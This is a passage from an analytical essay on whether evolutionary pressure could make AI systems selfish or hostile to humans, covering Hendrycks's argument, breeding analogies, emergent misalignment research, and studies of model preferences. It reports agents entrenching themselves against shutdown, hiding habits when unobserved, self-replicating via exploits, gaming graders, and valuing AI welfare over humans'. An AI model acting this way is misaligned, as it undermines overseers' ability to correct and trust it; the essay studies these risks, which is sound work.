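| A running copy of one model | Small: the weights are the same, and only instructions, tools and stored notes differ | Exact for the weights, but notes last only if someone saves them | Mostly due to demand for the model, not to differences between copies |
| A modified version of an open model | Large: anyone can retrain the weights | Strong: each version starts from its parent's weights | Large: people build on some versions and ignore others |
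| A company's next model | Large | Partial: the weights are often new, but much of the data, code and method is old | Real, but each company releases only a few models a year |

Modified versions of open models fit best. Hendrycks counts all three kinds, because he requires only that each generation resemble the one before it. He compares AIs to web browsers, which have no offspring either. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites, while Chrome did so well that its rivals now imitate it.

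In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but think this settles very little. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, variation comes in small random steps and each individual inherits from one or two parents. AI developers instead make large, deliberate changes, and mixing between companies' models leaves fewer differences for selection to act on. Most importantly, someone with foresight usually decides which systems to keep.

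### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in roughly five steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to their own purposes.
2. New agents will resemble successful earlier ones, through copying, modification or imitation.
3. Some traits will help agents spread. Being useful is one, but so are merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence over the people in charge.
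4. Competition will punish companies and states that insist on safer agents or closer supervision.
5. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and people will find it harder to correct this once AI systems develop the next generation.

For step 3, Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are much more likely to deactivate the first, so the second tends to last even if it has no desire to survive.

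The argument depends most on step 4, because without it people could refuse to use such agents. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an essay for *Time*, describes a chief executive whose AI assistant begins by drafting emails. After months without a mistake, the executive checks its work less and gives it access to bank accounts, then vaguer, larger tasks. Firms that supervise their AI more closely fall behind. In the end the executive's role is largely nominal, although each step was a sensible response to what rival firms were doing. Hendrycks expects the same between nations, where a government that holds back has to worry about a rival that doesn't.

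He adds that competition would favour agents with weaker rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "don't break the law" can do, plus some profitable illegal things. This helps only if the agent is good at judging how likely it is to be caught. An agent that often gets caught would cost its owner more in fines and lost customers than it earned, so the advantage depends on how well courts and regulators enforce the law.

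Hendrycks also considers whether the things that make animals cooperate would protect people. Animals help their relatives and others that can return the favour. But machines are not related to humans, and he thinks they would gain little from trading favours once they could do everything better themselves. He suggests that economic and international coordination on an unprecedented scale could still prevent this outcome.

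### Two variants over 50 rounds

A small advantage can change a population a great deal. Suppose 10% of the agents in use have a habit that secures their own continued use, such as keeping a company's records in a format no other agent can read. Call these the clinging agents. In each round of copying, people make 105 copies of clinging agents for every 100 they would make of the same number of ordinary ones. The ratio of clinging to ordinary agents then grows by 5% a round:

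ratio after *n* rounds = (10/90) × 1.05ⁿ

1.05⁵⁰ is about 11.5, so after 50 rounds the ratio is about 1.27 and the clinging agents make up 56% of the total. If they had started at 0.1%, they would have reached only 1.1%. The 50 rounds take half a century if each is a yearly model release, but about a year if each is a weekly update.

Suppose people notice the habit and remove a fraction *d* of the clinging agents in each round. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − *d*) per round instead of 1.05.

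| Clinging agents removed per round | Growth of the ratio per round | Clinging share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5% | 56% |
| 2% | +2.9% | 32% |
| 4.8% | about 0 | 10% |
| 10% | −5.5% | 0.7% |

People only have to remove slightly more clinging agents in each round than the habit of clinging adds, so they don't need to catch all or even most of them.

Engineers also have a tool that animal breeders mostly lacked, which shows up in the Price equation, the general formula for selection that Hendrycks cites:

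change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is how strongly an individual shows the trait, *w* is how many successors it leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures change in what one generation passes to the next. A breeder can stop an aggressive dog from having puppies but can't edit what the puppies inherit, whereas an engineer can retrain a model and pass the correction to every later copy. If retraining turned 10% of the clinging agents into ordinary ones each round, the clinging agents' share after 50 rounds would be about 0.5%.

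*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these routes mathematically. With selection alone, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour starts out rare. It adapts faster if individuals learn and pass on what they learned, and faster still if they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided the learning is effective enough. AI development increasingly uses all of these methods, so it reaches whatever target the developers set faster than biological evolution would, which makes the choice of target very important.

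### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich think that AI development resembles the breeding of dogs more than the evolution of wolves. They consider a population domesticated if people decide which individuals will have successors. For now, people make that decision for AI models, even where AI does much of the research.

They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His premises use Lewontin's broad definition, which covers dog breeding, but his conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody is choosing. Blind selection does tend to produce selfish creatures, because an urge to stay alive and gather resources helps an animal leave offspring in almost any environment. The results of breeding depend on what the breeder wants. People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now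 meek and obedient.

Breeding for usefulness tends to produce docility because being useful partly means following instructions. A coding agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product however clever it is, just as a sheepdog that ignores the shepherd is useless. Customers leave, and the developer retrains the model. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes today's models as obedient to the point of being annoyingly cautious and sycophantic, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong reasons to improve alignment.

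An AI system that is docile towards its owner can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping complete control of their reproduction.

They dispute Hendrycks's claim that competition erodes safety, arguing that it has improved safety in aviation. Passengers want to survive the flight, regulators impose standards, and an airline with a bad record can go out of business. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its workings are opaque. The visibility of the harm also matters, because everyone hears about a plane crash, but a firm might not notice for years that its agent had made itself hard to replace.

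The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with dogs too reassuring. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. They object that once a company publishes a model's weights, countless users, hobbyists and competitors shape what spreads, which looks more like an ecosystem than like breeding. Boudry answers that people bred most crops and dogs this way, through thousands of separate decisions, and that breeders with different tastes select for different traits. His answer works well for traits that only some people want, but less well for the clinging habit, which makes any agent harder to drop and so could spread among customers who agree on nothing else.

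Another objection is that farmers have selected animals for traits that leave human control intact, whereas selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry points to chess computers, which have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose chess moves, so more skill would not help it influence who copies it. An agent that writes software and talks to its owners has more ways to do so. Greater intelligence would not give it a reason to try, but would make it more effective if it had one.

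### When breeding would stop producing docility

Breeding works only while people decide which agents have successors and can tell which ones they want. Either condition could fail.

An agent that copied itself onto other computers would no longer depend on anyone's approval. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition among such agents would be gravely dangerous. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. To evolve, the copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, for example because each agent rewrote its own tools before copying itself. Most computer viruses spread without any source of mutations, so selection cannot improve them.

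Money could have a similar effect even if the agent never broke into anything. If some agents earned an income and rented their own servers, those that spent the income on more copies of themselves would soon outnumber those that handed it to an owner. A small-scale precedent is Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, without anyone choosing which survived. Boudry lists parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races among the results of such systems. Rainey (2023) notes that such digital organisms are far simpler than today's AI, but that they too benefit from anything that improves their access to scarce resources.

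People could also keep full control of machines' reproduction and still breed for the wrong thing. Farmers in Asia did this by accident when generations of weeders pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise in rice fields. The grass that survived came to look like rice, although no intent to deceive was involved.

The same could happen with the clinging agents. Suppose that one in a hundred of them, or 0.1% of all agents, shows the habit only when nobody is checking. People remove 10% of the visible ones per round and none of the hidden ones. After 50 rounds, almost all the visible ones are gone, and the hidden ones are only 1.3% of all agents. After 150 rounds, the hidden ones are 63%. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, when the evaluation has the wrong target, more searching brings the agents to the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance keeps improving.

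Boudry and Friederich suspect that this worry is circular, since an agent that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish. That is a fair objection for an agent that deceives people on purpose, but the grass shows that selection can favour a disguise without any intent to deceive. Boudry and Friederich also say that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Müller and colleagues answer that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that all animal breeders had the same limitation until recently. That is true, but sheep could not tell when they were being tested, and the o3 experiments described earlier suggest that some models behave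 differently depending on what they predict a grader will reward.

Boudry and Friederich expect that highly intelligent machines outside human control would plan their own development instead of evolving blindly by trial and error. This would weaken Hendrycks's argument but would not make humans much safer, because the machines would select for whatever they already valued.

### Evidence of selection among AI systems

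There is very little evidence that selection is already making deployed models more selfish. Nobody seems to have measured whether models or agents with self-serving habits spread faster than others. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators have no reproducible way to decide when a deployed system can evolve enough to need special controls.

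GPT-4o is perhaps the closest thing to the clinging agents. When OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The traits users liked had kept the model in use after OpenAI wanted to replace it. But OpenAI withdrew it again the following February, and those extra six months of use don't necessarily mean it left more successors.

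Laboratory work is further along. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that reproduce by writing out their own code, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. These models had inheritance and variation, but the simplest version copied itself too accurately to show selection, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent, involves selection over many generations, but this is breeding, because its makers chose the programming tests that determine which agents have successors.

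*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents under two kinds of competition in a simulated world, without telling them how to behave. When the agents had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9–14% of their actions, even under moderate pressure. When they all survived but had to attract mates to reproduce, there were no attacks. The models received no further training, so this was a change in behaviour, not evolution. Still, the result supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the effect of competition depends on what it takes to win.

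### Engineers as facilitators

"Engineers could create a species" is a slightly misleading way to put the apex predator argument if selection shapes software at all. Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a 2017 essay on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd* that software and human culture evolve together, with engineers acting more as facilitators than inventors. In his account, people keep, copy and improve the programs that benefit them, and those programs change how people live and work, and therefore what programs they want next.

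Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote in 1908 about the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boatbuilder copies an existing boat, and a badly made boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks human culture designs software in the same way. A programmer works in a language that has outlived its competitors and combines pieces that other people wrote and revised over many years, so the job is partly design and partly husbandry. No one person could have designed Google or Wikipedia as they are now.

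The comparison understates how much a few people can decide. A boatbuilder in Brittany could not control the sea, but a large AI company controls how it trains its models and can withdraw one from millions of users in an afternoon. Lee was also writing before today's large models, whose training is much more centralised than the gradual development of ordinary software. But he is right that customers, competitors and governments help decide which designs survive. Engineers would "create" a species of machines roughly as breeders created the dog, through many decisions that nobody planned as a whole. This makes an unwanted result easier to imagine, because no engineer would have to want it. It also means that no single company could prevent that result just by building its own models well.

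Lee is cautiously optimistic. Software depends on people to maintain it, and people depend on software such as banking systems. He thinks cultivating this mutual dependence makes a partnership more likely than annihilation. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a bolder version of the idea, in which humans and AI might eventually evolve into a single "evolutionary individual", as separate organisms did when the first complex cells formed. That precedent is not wholly comforting, because the bacteria that became part of those cells still supply the cells' energy as mitochondria but have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.

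## Whether machines would see humans as inferior

Premise 4 is only that machines will give humans little regard. A machine that competition had made selfish might have no opinion of humans, just as the lancet liver fluke has no opinion of the ant it sends up a blade of grass. The popular version of the apex predator argument includes the further claim that machines will come to see humans as inferior, which could mean several things.

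### Three meanings of "inferior"

Calling humans inferior might mean that they are less capable, that they matter less morally, or that they deserve contempt.

Whether humans are less capable than machines is a factual question, and a machine that concluded they are could be right. Smith (2026) argues in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that AI will overtake humans as the most intelligent thing on the planet within a couple of years, and arguably already has.

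Lower ability doesn't imply lower moral worth. A newborn baby is worse than an adult pig at almost everything, yet few people conclude that the pig matters more. To conclude that humans matter less because they are less capable, a machine would also have to accept that worth depends on ability, a principle that no test of ability can establish. Most people reject this principle when they think about other people, but many rely on something like it to explain why they eat pigs. The human writing used to train models includes both views.

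Seeing humans as worth less wouldn't imply contempt for them, either. Most people would save a child before a mouse, but they don't despise mice. Contempt usually involves blaming someone for falling short of a standard, such as courage or honesty, and it isn't obvious why a machine would hold humans to one. Smith's essay begins with his pet rabbit, which had bitten his finger by accident. Smith is far more intelligent than the rabbit, but he put on a band-aid and still calls the rabbit "a gentle beast". He adds that a pet tiger would have killed him, regardless of what it thought of him.

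Indifference requires none of these judgements. Suppose a machine gives every plan a score:

score = *G* + *w* × *H*

Here *G* is progress towards the machine's goal, *H* is the effect on human welfare, and *w* is the weight the machine gives to that effect. One plan drains a town's reservoir to cool a data centre, with *G* = 100 and *H* = −50. A slower plan leaves the reservoir alone, with *G* = 90 and *H* = 0. The machine drains the reservoir if 100 − 50*w* is more than 90, that is, if *w* is below 0.2. A machine with a weight of 0.1 would therefore drain the reservoir even though it gives some weight to human welfare.

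A machine that hated people would have a negative weight and would harm them even when it gained nothing, but the argument doesn't depend on such hatred. The weight needed to protect people also depends on what the machine stands to gain. If draining the reservoir were worth 1,000 instead of 100, only a weight above 18.2 would save the town. A firm rule against draining reservoirs would save it at any weight, which is one reason to give machines some fixed prohibitions as well as good intentions.

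### Models that said AI should rule

The best-known case of a model expressing contempt came from an experiment about computer code. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a narrow set of 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They first reported the results in early 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

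According to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When Betley and colleagues prompted it for philosophical thoughts, its answers sometimes included the claim that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. The researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones "emergent misalignment".

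*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their control experiments, which help explain the cause. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. In the educational examples, the assistant still wrote flawed code but was no longer deceiving anyone. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, as well as from the code itself.

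The model may have been playing a part. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found what it calls a "toxic persona", a pattern of internal activity that made misaligned answers more common when strengthened and less common when weakened. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in four open models. Strengthening just one pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

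The model may therefore have been imitating a stock villain when it answered that it wanted to enslave humans. This makes its answer poor evidence that a machine which thinks about humans will come to despise them. But an agent that imitates a villain can still do as much damage as a real one if it has access to a company's bank account.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the villain explanation. They reproduced the effect in several newer open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo 3.1. For each of 822 questions, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of the question and its representation of the harmful training data. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This pattern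 disappeared when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. They also found that rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content reduced misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. In their view, the training spreads bad behaviour to similar questions without giving the model a new character.

By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models contain the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Both accounts could be partly right, since a villain persona learned from stories might appear most readily on questions that resemble the harmful examples.

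The effect is also fragile, which suggests that it does not reflect a settled view of humanity. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model in turn on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the risky advice could misalign the model again.

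If stories about villains are part of the cause, developers could change the text they train models on. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text, which cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. However, harmful fine-tuning still made these models misaligned, just as it did models trained without the added documents. The documents seem to improve a model's default behaviour without protecting it from later harmful training.

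Emergent misalignment is thus weak evidence that machines would hold humans in lasting contempt, but better evidence that developers can produce contemptuous behaviour by accident. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to say anything about enslaving humans.

### How models weigh human and AI welfare

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to a judgement of moral worth. They described 500 outcomes, such as an AI gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders because models often favour the first option.

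Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², choosing the values that best predicted the model's answers:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. If outcome *x* scores one point more than *y* and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Such scores fitted the larger models better. The largest models contradicted themselves in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, for example by preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

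To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each group of people:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

*U* is the score for *N* lives in a group, *a* measures how much the number of lives matters, and *b* measures how much the model favours that group. If *a* is the same for two groups, one life in the first equals e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in the second. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers made the same kind of comparison for wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life. They found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

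These ratios may sound worse than they are, because a large ratio can come from a slight preference when the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices (a small *a*). With *a* = 1, a ratio of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 between the two values of *b*, and with the variances above, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 99% of the time. With *a* = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 gives the same ratio, but the model would make that choice only 59% of the time.

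Reassuringly, larger models more strongly opposed outcomes that gave AI coercive power, which is hard to reconcile with a growing wish to rule humans. But they were also less willing to have their values changed.

The forced choice may have created some of the preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. This is a serious problem for the claim about nationalities, but the study did not test human welfare against AI welfare. GPT-4o may have had no preference until it had to choose, or it may have learned that neutrality is the polite answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny favouring one country if asked directly.

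Newer models give unstable answers too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. They asked some questions on their own and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

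One example compares an AI's interests with human lives. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other three settings. This variation makes it hard to say that the model believes AI matters more than people.

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured how much the preferences AI models express depend on the form of the question. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes that might affect their own welfare, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. The questions came in five formats, including forced choices and direct requests for an exchange rate. Three models, one of them Claude, gave too many unusable answers for the main analysis. Among the other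 five, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format, and 12.4% persisted across formats. Hung estimates that a reliable ranking would take about 38 formats.

Together, these results suggest that models have stable preferences about large matters, such as avoiding nuclear war, but that nobody has yet found a stable judgement about whether AI matters more than people. This instability is only partly reassuring, because a model that valued human lives in one test may not do so in actual use.

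### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

Even a stable preference might have no influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. It first reproduced the finding that models have coherent preferences, using outcomes such as saving a certain number of people of a given nationality. Its fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking.

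Next, they had the models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version and low in the other. Three AI judges then compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

| What changed between the two entries | How often the judges preferred the first |
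|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea for great effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" writer against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, so the models' own rankings of the outcomes in the main test apparently did not affect their work. The other rows show that the models could improve their work and that the judges could notice the improvement. In the last row, the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences can affect how well they work.

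This weakens the alarming reading of *Utility Engineering*, since a model that ranks its own wellbeing above a human's may do nothing about it. It weakens reassuring answers just as much, since a model might say it values human lives but work no harder to save them, much as an indifferent model would. However, the experiment measured only writing quality, and Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about charitable donations and which requests they refused.

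### Models that prefer text written by AI

A model could treat people worse without expressing any view of them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a method that economists use to detect hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had models write alternatives. The same or other models then chose between items based on the descriptions. Human judges did the same without knowing who had written each description.

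| Item, and the model that wrote the AI description | How often AI models chose the AI description | How often human judges chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Product, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Product, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with humans matters because the AI-written descriptions might simply have been better. If so, human judges should have liked them as much as the models did, and for products they clearly did not. But only 13 humans took part, six for each kind of item, so the human percentages are rough. The judges were also research assistants, not people spending their own money.

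Models' preference for AI text could look like loyalty to their own kind. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general preferences would predict, and the margin of error included zero. The analysis would very probably have detected a preference of five points. Żatuchin also cites research in which models gave higher marks to text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. The simplest explanation for the bias is therefore that models prefer a familiar style, and a person who wrote in that style would presumably benefit too.

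The effect on people could still be large. Laurito and colleagues describe a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for an AI model to rewrite their work before other AI models will consider it properly. In a more speculative scenario, AI agents trade mostly with each other and gradually push humans out of the economy. Neither scenario requires a machine to know that it is dealing with a human or to see humans as inferior. Models from rival companies also favoured the same texts without any agreement to do so, which bears on whether machines would side with each other. But the models in this study are now old, and Żatuchin's reanalysis added no newer ones.

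### Whether a wiser mind would be kinder

Some people expect greater intelligence itself to solve the problem. A commentary published by the Boston broadcaster GBH asks whether the weak can persuade the strong that they matter, and suggests that machines smarter than humans might also be more reasonable.

One version of this argument relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It has four steps:

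1. There are moral truths.
2. A more intelligent mind is better at discovering truths, including moral ones.
3. One of these truths is that human welfare matters.
4. A mind that recognises this will act on it.

Another version appeals to history. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral concern began with family and tribe and has gradually spread to other nations, other races and animals, in large part through reasoning. He argued that people who have to justify their conduct to others cannot just say "because it benefits me". They need reasons that anyone could accept, and it is hard to explain why those reasons should apply only to their own group. If reasoning widened human concern, a machine that reasons better might extend its concern further, and that concern would include humans.

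Factory farming is the hardest case for the historical version of the argument. According to United Nations figures, people killed between six and seven billion chickens for food in 1961 and now kill more than 70 billion a year. Over the same period, scientists learned far more about what animals feel, and many countries passed laws to protect them. The European Union, for example, banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. Concern for animals grew, but it was too weak to stop a profitable practice from harming more of them.

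A defender of the argument can reply that people eat chicken because it is cheap and tasty, and that many would stop if something else were just as good. Similarly, a superintelligent machine might have so many resources that it could be kind to humans while giving up almost nothing. But a machine with large-scale goals could find a use for nearly any amount of land and energy, so leaving enough for people would still mean having less for its goals. Reasoning was also not the only thing that widened the circle of moral concern, because slaves, workers and women fought for their rights, and chickens cannot organise to do the same. Whether humans could bargain with machines would depend on how much power they still had, even though kindness was supposed to protect them regardless of their power.

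The realist version has its own difficulty at step 4. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge that an action is right and feel no motivation to do it. A survey of American professors by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust offers some evidence about people. Around 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with about 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and their behaviour was not clearly better than the other groups', which suggests that studying ethics had changed their opinions more than their behaviour.

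Some philosophers would answer that anyone who is wholly unmoved has not really made a moral judgement. This makes step 4 true by definition, but the problem then applies to step 2. A machine could predict perfectly which actions humans call wrong, and use those predictions in its plans, without ever making a moral judgement in this stronger sense. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a machine.

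Step 3 is also less secure than it looks. An impartial mind might agree that human welfare matters but conclude that something else matters more, such as the welfare of a far larger number of machines, if machines can have welfare. Some humans already lean this way. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone. It also reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

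In their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they care about all minds, including artificial ones. But they argue that most possible minds would not share this concern, so a machine that replaced humans would probably not fill the universe with flourishing lives of any kind. Like the orthogonality thesis, this argument is little help in predicting which minds engineers will build, but it is a fair reply to anyone who expects intelligence alone to produce kindness. Concern for others needs a cause, and in humans part of that cause was evolving with children to look after and neighbours they needed.

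### Hinton's chickens and mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in a June 2025 podcast interview that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the apex intelligence should "ask a chicken".

The chicken comparison illustrates little regard well. Few people hate chickens or spend time judging them inferior. They want cheap meat, and the price barely reflects the chicken's welfare. The comparison is a weaker forecast than the earlier example of the farmer who drains a marsh, because a machine would have little use for human bodies.

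In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that developers try to build something like a maternal instinct into AI, so that it would still look after people once it became more powerful than them. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution gave mothers an instinct to care. He admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct into AI technically.

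The proposal has one advantage over trying to keep machines submissive. A machine that can program itself might remove an inconvenient restriction, but a machine that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring. Hinton pointed out that most mothers would not want to switch off their maternal instinct, because they don't want their children to die. In the reservoir example, the machine would not want to lower its own *w*, because it could foresee that a later version of itself would then drain the reservoir.

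The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing. She called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency, a description that does not fit a baby's situation. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between humans and AI.

Their objection exposes a weakness in the comparison. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and when it sees a doctor, and her aims prevail in any important conflict. If machines cared for humans as mothers do, premise 4 could therefore be false and humans could still be dominated, though kindly. Children also grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas humans might never catch up with the machines looking after them.

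Real maternal care is also less dependable than the proposal suggests. In many species, mothers abandon or kill weak offspring when food is short, and a mother's devotion to her own young can make her dangerous to the young of others. *Positive Alignment* (2026) therefore describes both possibilities and risks in using biological nurturing as a model for AI.

Developers would also need to know whether they had succeeded. A model that seeks reward could learn to sound caring because graders like it. Similarly, the late version of o3 kept its promises far more often when it expected honesty to score well. Developers could see the model's *w* only when harming people benefited the model more than helping them and it believed that nobody was grading the result.

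## Whether machines would act against humans

Machines could have little regard for humans without acting against them, just as most people have little regard for beetles but never go out of their way to harm one. Premise 5, that machines will act against humans, therefore requires a separate motive. In the popular version of the argument, that motive comes from an analogy with human history: clever apes came to dominate other animals, so cleverer machines will want to dominate people.

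### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this argument confuses an ability with a desire. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he blames a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes more to Nietzsche's will to power than to science. He argues that intelligence helps people reach goals but does not supply them, and that humans have both intelligence and ambition because both helped their ancestors compete.

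The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. People assume the two always go together because intelligence helped ancestral primates win rank and mates. Female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals, live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. The sexes presumably do not differ much in intelligence, so the difference in behaviour must have another cause, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun expect people to use AI as a weapon, but they expect the weapons to stay under human command.

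LeCun later applied this to the phrase "apex species". According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he said while at Meta that the debate wrongly equates intelligence with dominance, since the smartest person in a company is not automatically the boss. More recently, at a 2026 summit in India, he questioned whether superintelligence was near, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports. This objection challenges premise 2 but doesn't address how such a machine would behave.

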